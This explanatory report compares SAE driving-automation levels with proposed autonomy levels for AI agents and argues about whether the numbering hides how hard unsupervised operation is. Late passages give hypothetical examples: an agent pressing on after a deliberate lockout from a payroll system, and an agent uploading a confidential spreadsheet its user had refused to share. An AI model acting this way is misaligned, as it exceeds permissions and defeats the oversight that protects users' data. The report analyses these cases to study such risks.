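# Do autonomy levels hide how hard the final levels are? Driving automation and AI agents compared

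## The two kinds of level scheme and the claim about them

Driving automation is hardware and software that perform some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Engineers, regulators and journalists grade it from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere a competent driver could. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued these levels in January 2014 in a standard called J3016. Several authors have since proposed similar levels for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. Both kinds of scale are level schemes, meaning numbered scales that sort systems by how much they do without a human.

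The idea is older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a proposal for grading the risks of AI agents inside companies, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. People were also criticizing level schemes before J3016. This report examines the complaint that numbered levels make the last steps look about as hard as the earlier ones, although the step to working without a supervisor is far harder.

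### The six levels of driving automation

SAE International classifies systems by who does each part of the driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, April 2021 edition) defines driving as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to whatever appears on it, planning maneuvers and signaling. It excludes choosing a destination and a departure time.

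The fallback is what a person or a system does when the system can no longer carry on with the task, because a part has failed or the vehicle is leaving the conditions the system was designed for. It often ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state to which a driver or a system brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. The conditions a system is designed for are its operating domain, which J3016 calls the operational design domain. One system's domain might be limited to freeways with good lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather. Another's might be a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

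| Level | SAE name | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who handles the fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system: the system does one of the two | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
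| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A level applies to a feature, not to a whole car. The same car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks it, and the level that applies at any moment is that of the feature in use.

Two changes in the table matter most. The first is from Level 2 to Level 3, when the human stops watching the road. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but it cannot recognize everything on the road, so the driver has to keep watching and correct it immediately. A Level 3 system monitors the road itself. The person in the driver's seat may look away, but must notice a request to take over and act on it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International compares this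 readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it.

The human is the fallback at Level 3 but not at Level 4. If a Level 3 traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it prompts the person to take over and drive around the wreck. When a Level 4 taxi in a city center suffers a serious fault, it turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for assistance, with no help from anyone on board. Some Level 3 features can also stop safely by themselves when there is an empty shoulder alongside, but they are still Level 3, because Level 4 requires that ability whenever it is needed. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, a person prompted to drive at Level 3 does so "to maintain safety", and at Level 4 only to reach the destination. If a Level 4 passenger sleeps through the end of the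 freeway, the car stops by itself.

People evidently found it hard to tell Level 3 from Level 4. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), which announced the new edition, lists clearer language on the difference between them as the first change.

Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 removes the limits on the operating domain but doesn't change anyone's role. Level 4 limits can be very tight, as for the airport shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks for decades, or fairly loose, as for a robotaxi in city traffic. Reaching "the final levels" can therefore mean removing the need for a human, which is what the argument about supervision concerns, or removing the limits on the domain.

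Levels 1 and 2 are supervised, meaning the system acts while a human watches or approves and is responsible for catching its errors. Levels 4 and 5 are unsupervised, meaning no human is responsible for catching the system's errors in time. Level 3 fits neither description well. Nobody is watching, so nobody is well placed to catch a mistake the system misses, but someone must be ready to respond when the system prompts them. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the human's role as "you drive, you monitor" up to Level 2, "you must be available to take over upon request" at Level 3, and "you ride" at Levels 4 and 5.

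Unsupervised operation can still involve people. A Level 4 car may stop for an object in its lane and contact a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. J3016 calls this remote assistance. The car still drives itself, and it must keep itself safe even if no advice comes.

### Levels for AI agents

"Agent" is a much less precisely defined word than "car". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. They quote two company definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes independence, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's emphasizes control, with a language model directing its own process and tool use. For a comparison with cars, it is enough to define an AI agent as software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools to reach a goal.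 The tools might be a web browser and a code editor, and the goal might be to write a research report or repair a program.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user, who is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and an observer at Level 5. In the paper's running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At Level 1, the user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries and summarizes reports on demand. At Level 4, the agent plans and carries out the research, and turns to the user only when it needs something such as a password or a signature on a consequential step. At Level 5, the agent delivers the report without involving the user, who can read a log of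 what it did but can intervene only by shutting it off.

Both schemes describe how work is divided between a person and a machine, but their level numbers do not match. A Level 4 car never needs its passenger to intervene, whereas a Level 4 agent in this scheme still stops and waits for its user when it gets stuck, which is closer to what a Level 3 car does. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) follows the driving levels more closely, with agent levels that run from 0 to 5 and a Level 3 agent that may ask a human to take over.

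The distinction between supervised and unsupervised operation applies fairly easily to agents. For example, an agent is supervised if a programmer reads every change it makes to a program before the change goes live. It is unsupervised if it deploys its own changes and people learn of a mistake only from its effects. The distinction depends on whether a human has the job of catching errors in time, so a log that somebody might read next week does not count as supervision.

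### The argument in five premises

*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) gives one reason for numbering levels of autonomy. The car industry relies on standardized levels "to chart progress in self-driving", and the paper argues that software engineering needs something comparable. This use worries critics because charting progress encourages people to extrapolate from it.

In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who then ran the self-driving car project that became Waymo, objected to the conventional wisdom that engineers would improve driver assistance bit by bit until it turned into self-driving. According to the transcript at Digitalcast, he likened this to expecting that someone who worked hard enough at jumping would one day fly. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) recommended the talk to anyone wondering why the project had chosen to build a fully self-driving vehicle.

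Joined to the complaint about level schemes, the remark becomes an argument with five premises:

1. People read the levels as a ladder of similar steps.
2. Level schemes define each level by who does what, and not by how difficult the level is to reach.
3. Difficulty rises sharply where supervision ends.
4. Steady progress through the lower levels therefore does not predict the upper ones.
5. The same holds for AI agents.

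The two premises need different kinds of evidence. Testing whether people see a ladder of similar steps means looking at what journalists, investors and engineers write and expect. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) draw on three years of work and interviews with developers of the technology to argue that the SAE levels support a myth that automation increases linearly. Someone who ranks Level 4 above Level 2 but expects the later steps to be harder is not making this mistake. The premise about definitions can be checked against the text of each scheme.

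The claim that difficulty rises sharply is about engineering. In this report, the "late jump" means a much larger rise in difficulty at the step to unsupervised operation than at the steps before it. Difficulty could be measured by years of work, money spent, or how rarely the system may fail, and a jump on one of these measures need not be a jump on another. Where the jump occurs is also somewhat unclear for cars, because supervision ends in two stages, when the human stops watching and when the human stops being the fallback. Urmson's contrast between driver assistance and self-driving spans both. Stayton and Stilgoe also mention that researchers have been surprised to find that Level 3 might be harder to engineer than Level 4, because people are bad at monitoring a system and taking over from it. If so, difficulty does not always rise with the level number.

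The late jump does not by itself make the final levels hard to predict. Suppose a supervised car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and the public would accept it without supervision at one error every million miles. If the error rate halves every year, this thousandfold gap closes in ten years, since ten halvings divide the rate by 1,024. The arrival date is then easy to forecast despite the large jump. For prediction to fail, something else must also go wrong. The halving might slow down, for example, or the errors that matter without a supervisor might not show up in supervised miles.

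The claim that the same holds for AI agents combines several claims, about readers, definitions, difficulty and prediction, and each could turn out differently for software. For example, an agent drafting a report can often pause when it is unsure, while a car at speed cannot simply do so. Whether such differences remove the late jump in difficulty or only move it depends on the task.

Any of the premises can fail alone, and part of the claim may still hold. If everyone already expected the final levels to be much harder, the late jump in difficulty would still be real, but the levels wouldn't hide it from anyone. If difficulty rose evenly, people who assumed the levels were evenly spaced would be right, but only by luck, since the numbers record roles. The argument could also hold in full for cars without showing anything about agents.

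The word "hide" is also ambiguous, because the fault could lie in the scheme or in how people read it. Stayton and Stilgoe blame the scheme. They call the abuses "a function of the SAE levels themselves" and say developers of new schemes should avoid numbered levels that implicitly rank the categories by difficulty and value. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) likewise describes the driving levels as misleading one-dimensional thinking. Earlier, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many military studies of "levels of autonomy" in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and called them counter-productive. Its main objection was a different one, that such studies draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with its operator. But it also complained that they wrongly imply discrete levels of intelligence.

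On the other side, SAE International warns in J3016 that its numbers do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, so a reader who treats them as a measure of progress is misreading the standard. PAVE, a public education campaign about automated vehicles, falls somewhere between the two positions. Its *Safe Autonomy* says that the higher numbers are "not a linear progression" and that the public discussion is full of confusion and misuse, but it puts much of the blame on a scheme that engineers wrote from an engineering point of view. PAVE proposes different categories, based on how people will use the vehicles. If the only problem were how people read the levels, a smaller change might be enough, such as publishing some measure of reliability next to the level.

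## What the SAE driving levels measure

A nominal scale uses numbers only as names, so bus route 40 isn't more of anything than route 20. An ordinal scale ranks things without showing how far apart they are. The winner of a marathon may beat the runner-up by one second, and the runner-up may beat third place by ten minutes. An interval scale also has equal steps, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. Saying that a project at Level 4 is four fifths of the way from Level 0 to Level 5 makes sense only if the levels form an interval scale.

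The answer also depends on what the level numbers are meant to measure. The SAE levels could rank systems by how much of the driving they do without ranking them by how hard they are to build, just as house numbers show the order of houses on a street but not their prices.

### Ordered by role, not by difficulty

In section 8.3 of the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". They imply no order of merit, technological sophistication or deployment, so a Level 4 feature is not necessarily better than a Level 2 feature. The section also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7. Even a Level 3 feature that can usually stop safely by itself is not a "partial" Level 4 feature, because someone still has to be ready when it can't.

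Suppliers had begun to talk about "Level 2-Plus" systems, but Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, said in a 2021 interview with SAE International that "there are no in-betweens". A company can't say that its car does all the driving and also ask the driver to watch for its mistakes.

The ban on fractions makes sense, but "nominal" seems too strong. At each level from 1 to 4, the system takes over a job that the human had at the level below and keeps the jobs it already had, so the levels rank systems by their share of the work. SAE International also uses ranking terms. It calls Levels 1 and 2 the "lower" levels and Levels 3 to 5 the "upper" ones, and it explains that a Level 5 feature would not automatically be "demoted" to Level 4 for failing on one particular road.

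The tension is clearest in section 8.14, on the standard's origins. The committee took most of its scheme from five levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had published in 2013. It added Level 5 and what it calls "categorical distinctions that provide for a step-wise progression through the levels". The phrase predates 2021. OEM Off-Highway's *Levels of driving automation are defined in new SAE International standard J3016*, a summary of the original standard, lists the same progression among its features.

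The two sections are compatible if the levels progress in the roles they assign but not in merit, sophistication or deployment. On that reading, the levels rank systems by the share of driving they do, but not by difficulty. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the system a second continuous control task, going from Level 3 to Level 4 gives it a job that comes up only when something goes wrong, and going from Level 4 to Level 5 changes nobody's role. These changes have no common unit, so the steps can't be compared in size. The premise that the levels record who does what, and not how hard it is, therefore holds for the SAE scheme.

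### Two axes in one number

The SAE levels rank systems by role, but Level 5 also depends on the conditions in which a system can operate. In section 6, SAE International notes that a system's role is independent of those conditions. Adaptive cruise control, for example, does the same job whether it works only at low speeds, only at high speeds or at all speeds. A full description would therefore need two axes, one for the human's role and one for the operating domain, but the standard merges them into a single set of levels "for simplicity".

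The standard uses airport shuttles to show that a higher level is not always harder to build. The shuttles follow a fixed course, closed off by physical barriers and sheltered from the weather. They count as Level 4 because nobody on board has to watch the track or take over, and they have existed for decades. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build, even though it still relies on a person as its fallback.

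| | Simple domain | Complex domain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is the fallback (Level 3) | Slow freeway traffic jams | Open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather |
| System is the fallback (Level 4) | Airport shuttle on an enclosed course | Robotaxi in a city |

The comparison runs diagonally across this table, from the bottom left to the top right. It is enough to show that the levels don't rank systems by difficulty. But it doesn't show that removing the human is easy. The shuttle's builders avoided most of the difficulty by building walls. To find out what it costs to remove the human, one has to stay within a column and compare systems that work in the same domain. There, a Level 4 system has to do everything a Level 3 system does, and also reach a safe stop without help. (The Level 3 system has the separate problem of handing over to a person who may not be ready.)

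The late jump is therefore better stated as the claim that, in a given domain, working without a supervisor is far harder than working with one. The level numbers can't express this claim because they leave out the domain. "Level 4 is far harder than Level 2" is false for some pairs of systems, including the shuttle and a Level 2 feature that copes with a wide range of roads.

Stayton and Stilgoe similarly complain that Level 4 covered both Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the low-speed shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport, which had little in common. They also point to railways, where tight control of the surroundings made automation possible much earlier. London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since it opened in 1987.

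Merging the axes also produces apparent contradictions. Stayton and Stilgoe report that John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told technology conferences in 2017 that fully self-driving cars had arrived. A year later, he doubted that anyone would ever reach Level 5. Both statements can be true, because a car that needs no human in some places may still be unable to drive everywhere.

SAE International's remedy is to state the level and the domain together, which it calls a "usage specification". The phrase "a Level 4 car" leaves out the domain. The domain also needs interpretation, because a company may restrict where its cars go to protect revenue or limit its risk, rather than because the technology would fail elsewhere. Level 5 allows such restrictions too, so a car that could drive on every road in the United States could still be Level 5 if the law kept it out of Canada and Mexico.

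### A level states an intention

According to section 8.2, SAE International has manufacturers assign a feature's level based on what they designed it to do, and no set of tests could fully verify that level. Levels aren't based on behavior because a Level 3 car would then change level whenever the person in the driver's seat fell asleep. Under the actual rule, the car stays at Level 3, and the sleeping person is still the fallback but is failing to perform that role.

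The same rule applies to prototypes. A test car that its makers are developing for Level 4 is a Level 4 car, even if a safety driver sits behind the wheel and has to intervene. Suppose one company's prototype needs its safety driver to intervene every ten miles, while another company's cars have carried passengers for years with nobody in the front seat. Both are Level 4, even though getting from the first to the second may be most of the work of making a car driverless.

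Stayton and Stilgoe reject this way of counting. They argue that a car that needs a backup driver to be safe is in practice no higher than Level 3, and carries the risks of complacency and botched handovers. Going by the text of the 2021 edition, they are wrong about the classification, but they are right that a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver is supervised on the road. The level therefore indicates whether a car's makers intend a human to supervise it, but doesn't reliably indicate whether one is supervising it today.

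Companies can also understate a car's level. Philip Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, describes a "level two loophole" in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. A company testing Level 3, 4 or 5 technology on public roads tries to escape oversight by telling regulators that its cars are only Level 2 because a human driver is minding them. That classification is incorrect under Section 8.2 of J3016. But J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements, so it doesn't by itself give regulators a way to stop the practice.

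### Who reads the levels as a ladder

Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's self-driving car project, faulted the numbering of the levels in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (Robohub, 2018). When NHTSA published its first levels, Templeton writes, none of the vehicles they described existed, so the numbering amounted to a prediction that companies would start with driver assistance and build each level on the one before. Many people at car companies liked this idea, he says, because their expertise in driver assistance would give them a head start. Yet when Google pushed for the first self-driving car law, in Nevada, the same industry insisted that the law had nothing to do with driver assistance, and the law exempted those systems.

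The products didn't reach the market in the order of the levels either. Templeton says the first was the Navia, a slow shuttle with no controls for a driver, which would count as Level 4. Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot came later, and Audi's claim to be selling Level 3 came after that. This supports SAE International's statement that the level numbers don't give the order of deployment. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, since a slow shuttle is on the easy side of the table above. Templeton also suggests that the levels played a small part in fatal Tesla crashes, because drivers who think of Autopilot as a lower grade of self-driving car will trust it too much. This is plausible, but Templeton offers no evidence about what those drivers believed.

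Hopkins and Schwanen (2021), in *Talking about automated vehicles*, make this criticism more generally. They describe the levels as sequential steps with "performative effects", meaning that the levels influence what people do and expect as well as describing machines. The carmakers' enthusiasm for the progression would be one such effect. Stayton and Stilgoe attribute the problem partly to Level 5, which the SAE committee added to the German BASt scheme. BASt's top level still had limits, but Level 5 has none, so it gives the sequence a natural end point that people then treat as the goal.

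People often read the levels as a ranking. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) reviewed criticisms of J3016 in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* and found that people still use the levels ordinally, regardless of the standard's wording. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) blog says that the degree of automation "increases on a gradient". The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes remote assistance as a step on the "path to Level 5 autonomy". Even PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, which calls for a different scheme for public use, says that higher numbers indicate "more capable" technology.

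SAE International has contributed to this. Its announcement of a new consumer chart, *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), called the standard the industry's most-cited reference for the "capabilities" of automated vehicles and described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy". The 2021 version of the standard advises against using the word "autonomous" and against describing the vehicle, rather than the driving, as automated.

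It is much harder to show that readers think the steps are equal. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, treats Level 5 as the next level after Waymo's robotaxis, but also promises to explain why it is "so hard to achieve", so the article doesn't present the steps as equal. A reader who pictures the levels this way could still underestimate the step from Level 2 to Level 4, since the warning is about Level 5, where the domain becomes unlimited.

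Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 92% of European consumers thought that many brands were already selling self-driving cars, when no Level 3 car had reached the European market. The surveys don't settle whether the SAE levels cause this confusion, since many of those consumers may never have seen them. The same study found that product names influenced drivers, who felt less responsible for driving safely when a system was called "auto" or "automatic" than when it was called an "assistant".

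A survey by the market research firm J.D. Power asked drivers to choose among seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". Those who thought they knew more about the technology did worse. Koopman argues in Streetsblog that the question made no sense in J3016's terms. The standard discourages the word "self-driving" and reserves "full" automation for Level 5, so one of the two answers the survey marked as correct, a description of Level 4, was wrong. J.D. Power had worked with a vehicle technology consortium at MIT and with PAVE, so the survey is better evidence of confusion among experts than among drivers. Koopman asks what hope ordinary consumers have if those groups get the terms wrong.

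The experts also disagree about what Level 3 allows. In the interview quoted above, Wendling says the upper levels free the person in the driver's seat "to do other things". According to Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars*, Koopman says J3016 never describes Level 3 as "eyes off road" and concludes that the person may not nap or watch a video. Both views have some support in J3016, under which the person need not supervise the system but must notice an obvious failure, such as a broken suspension part, that might not trigger a request to take over.

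Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart* reports that the US Department of Transportation built the six levels into its policy on automated vehicles. Koopman's *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) warns that statements about J3016 are often inaccurate or misleading, and stresses the importance of getting it right in standards and regulations. Some laws do use the ranking soundly. J3016 mentions state laws that define an "autonomous" vehicle as, roughly, one at Level 3 or above. These laws use the order of the levels only to separate systems that do all the driving from systems that don't, a distinction the levels are defined to make.

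Firms have the most to gain from a loose reading of the levels. Stayton and Stilgoe say in their abstract that the levels now benefit technology developers "far more than" they serve the public interest. A column from the trade magazine *EE Times*, reposted on a forum as *Colin EE Times* (2022), complains that suppliers have substituted the levels for real progress, with a race to Level 5, then to Level 4, and then headlines about Level 3.

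### Other categories, and the case for the levels

Most of the proposed replacements have fewer categories and no numbers. The *EE Times* column lists the four categories that Koopman recommends: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. Koopman sorts vehicles by who is responsible for driving and for safety. Because testing is a separate category, a prototype with a safety driver could not be mistaken for a finished driverless car or for ordinary driver assistance. PAVE presents Koopman's categories as a complement to the SAE levels, with the categories for public discussion and the levels for engineers. Templeton would separate driver assistance from self-driving entirely and sort self-driving cars by where they drive, such as on highways, fast city streets or slow ones. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, uses three modes: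 assisted, automated and autonomous driving.

It is uncertain whether any of these would mislead people less. In *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018) surveyed consumers on how well they understood J3016 and a plainer alternative, which had mixed results. Kim and colleagues report that a later study by Seppelt's group found no best wording for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Drawing on a workshop with seven experts and a review of documents, Kim and colleagues conclude that J3016 needs updating but that a clearly better scheme is hard to find.

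Wendling defends J3016 as "a convention" that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and adds that people couldn't even have these arguments without its vocabulary. For example, a driverless car may meet a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If a remote worker steers the car around it with a joystick, the feature is Level 3. If the worker sends instructions and the car does the driving, it is Level 4. The two would look alike to a passenger, but the standard separates them by what the system has to do. Eley, King and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, that common terms helped engineers learn from one another and that later editions added human roles and fleet operations. SAE International published their report, so it is hardly independent.

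On this view, the levels were never presented as a measure of difficulty, and the text of the standard supports this. The standard also makes clear where supervision ends. Wendling says the committee wanted "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5, and the consumer chart puts the two groups in different colors, so readers can see that something important changes at Level 3.

Wendling also argues, less convincingly, that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". But the standard's own guiding principles include being useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". The committee meant the standard to serve journalists and the public, so it bears some responsibility when they misread it.

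Wendling also supplies what may be the best evidence for the critics. The committee tried to design a graphic that could one day go on the window stickers of new cars, but gave up because it found no correct way to depict the work of noticing and responding to objects and events. Wendling told SAE International that this is "the tough part of this technical challenge", and that engineers could already automate steering and speed. In a table of roles, steering and speed share one column and watching the road has another of the same width. The table is accurate about who does what, but readers can't tell from it that watching the road takes most of the engineering.

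SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began revising J3016, their joint document, in August 2023. The new edition, which the standards seller Nimonik dates to September 2026, replaces the short names of the levels but keeps the numbers 0 to 5. The old names, such as "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full", mostly described degrees of automation. SAE International now describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". It says the new wording should make the differences between levels easier to understand.

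## What the levels proposed for AI agents measure

The SAE levels cover one activity, driving, and classify automation by who does each part of it. AI agents do many kinds of work, from repairing software to answering customers, so there is no standard list of parts to divide between a person and a machine. Anyone who proposes levels for agents has to grade something else, and the proposals so far differ so much that two agents at "Level 4" on different scales may have little in common.

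### What changes from one level to the next

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. It defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, so an agent's level does not depend on how capable it is. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody checking its sums, while an agent with many powerful tools has low autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

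*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to grade the range of tasks an agent does without oversight. An A.1 agent does one task by itself. An A.2 agent does several, but its principal (the person or group it works for) must be ready to take control at any time. An A.3 agent does most tasks and needs input only for "critical determinations". An A.4 agent does everything in certain circumstances, and an A.5 agent does everything without oversight.

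The levels are worded as if autonomy grew task by task, from one task to a range, then a majority, then all of them. But the tasks left over at A.3 are the critical ones, and an agent that handles nine decisions in ten may be far from handling the tenth. These levels can therefore hide a late jump in difficulty, just as the driving levels can. A.4 also requires less autonomy than its SAE counterpart, because the principal resumes oversight when the circumstances change or the agent misbehaves. This makes a human the fallback, as at SAE Level 3.

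Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's power to change its surroundings on a separate scale, from E.0 to E.5. An agent that can make only limited changes to the physical world scores E.3, the same as a more powerful agent that can act only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it reliably behaves as people want.

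*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* stays closest to the driving levels. Its Level 3 example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At Level 4, a warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence, and supervisors can override it. At Level 5, a digital agronomist runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest without human oversight. The job changes along with the level, so these examples can't show how hard it is to remove the human. The operating domain is looser than in J3016, since the warehouse robot might deliberately break through its fence to get explosives away from a fire.

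*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's answer. At the second, the answer determines which of two paths the program takes. At the third, the model chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it determines whether the program keeps running. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

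These levels don't depend on whether anyone is watching. An agent that pays invoices overnight with nobody checking could be a "multi-step agent", one level below the top, while a coding assistant that writes and runs a ten-line script as its user watches would seem to be "fully autonomous". The paper's text reserves that term for systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude the assistant, but its table of levels doesn't mention constraints. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building the top level because they find that the risks to people grow as users give up control, so their scale ranks systems by danger more than by progress.

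### Capability and permission

According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), some definitions of "autonomy" refer to the absence of human oversight, and others to the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. An agent can have either without the other, so the paper uses separate sets of levels for supervision and capability.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), connects capability and autonomy. It grades capability by comparison with skilled adults. A "Competent" general system performs at least at the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and an "Exceptional" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Six separate levels of autonomy range from no AI, through AI as a tool, to AI as a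 fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but doesn't require it, so a designer may still use a very capable system as a tool. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates the framework highly for stating exactly what role autonomy plays.

Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to become workable only with an Exceptional or Superhuman general system. Their top autonomy level also assumes that the agent acts as people want without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. A developer can't give an agent these qualities by removing its approval button. They also warn that progress between capability levels "may be nonlinear", so the steps may not be equal. The capability levels are based on percentiles, which don't measure how often a system fails. For example, a translator who outperforms 99% of professionals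 on a typical page might still get one contract clause in a hundred badly wrong.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from ExxonMobil that rates an agent's capability and permission on separate scales. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns results when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1, "hands on", to A5, "mind off". The idea comes from ordinary workplaces, where an employee may be able to do something and still need approval. An agent's capability sets the highest permission it can have. Reviewers then lower the permission, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

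One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable enough for A4, but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so the company holds it at A3, where a person supervises it. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment already down a well. The first system's component agents are each only at C3 but together reach C4, so capability can rise without a better model.

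People stop supervising individual steps at A4. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay below that level and ask for much stronger justification for those that don't, so they do warn readers about the move to A4. But their capability levels describe kinds of skill, such as planning and coordinating tools, not how often an agent fails. A C5 agent might be able to plan a whole factory's work and still get one day in ten wrong. The limit that capability places on permission is also hard to defend in simple settings. A C1 model may run only when a person calls it, even if its mistakes would be harmless, whereas a simple shuttle on an enclosed track can be Level 4 under J3016.

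### What the top levels leave out

Before leaving an agent unsupervised, a person would want to know how often it fails, where it works, what happens when it gets stuck and who is responsible for any harm. The table shows whether each scheme's definition of its top level covers these points.

| Scheme | What the levels grade | Error rate | Operating domain | Fallback | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
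| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Not stated | Not stated | The agent retries or works around the problem; the user has an off-switch | Not stated |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of the program | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The range of tasks done without oversight | Not stated | Unlimited: all tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
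| *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* | Independence from a human teammate | Not stated | Unlimited: all conditions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues | The working relationship that capability unlocks | Not stated | Not stated | The agent knows when to consult humans | Not stated |
| Zheng and colleagues | What an organization permits | Not stated | Boundaries that people set in advance | Not stated | The organization that delegates the authority |

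Neither J3016 nor any of the agent schemes gives an error rate. Driving and agent levels differ more in what the system does when it can't continue. A Level 5 car has to stop safely, whereas a Level 5 agent in the user-role scheme keeps trying or finds another way. That persistence is harmless when a web page won't load, but undesirable when the agent has been locked out of a payroll system for a good reason.

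Agent levels can include the domain and the fallback. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts J3016 to organizations' information systems. The operating domain becomes the range of situations in which a policy is valid, and the safe stop becomes a rollback to a stable state. A Level 3 system in this model passes anything outside its domain to a person. A Level 4 system may also take highly critical actions, but only within a bounded domain and under a rule about reversibility. A rollback works for a database that a company can restore from a backup, but not for an email that a customer has already read.

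### Removing the approval step

At Level 4, the research agent in the user-role scheme still asks its user for passwords to scholarly databases, a key to an analysis tool and approval of the report's format. If the developer removes the approval step and tells the agent to work without its user, the agent skips the articles it can't open, analyzes the data another way, picks a format and delivers the report. It is then at Level 5, although its model, tools and computer are the same and the change might have taken a few minutes.

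Now suppose the user had been refusing one request in fifty, including one to upload a confidential spreadsheet to an online analysis tool. At Level 5, the agent uploads the spreadsheet. It is no more likely to make mistakes than before, but nobody stops the ones the user would have caught. Moving an agent to the top level is therefore easy, but doing so safely may be hard.

How hard it is to remove the approval step depends on the job. For a research report, the step may not have mattered much, because the agent chose its datasets without asking even at Level 4, and the user can read the report before relying on it with or without the step. If a developer removes the same step from an agent that pays suppliers, a wrong payment may go out before anyone sees it.

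A driver can't raise a car's SAE level by doing less. If the driver of a Level 2 car climbs into the back seat, the car is still Level 2, because the system has taken on no new job. The user-role levels proposed for AI agents depend on what the user stops doing, even if nothing takes over the user's job.

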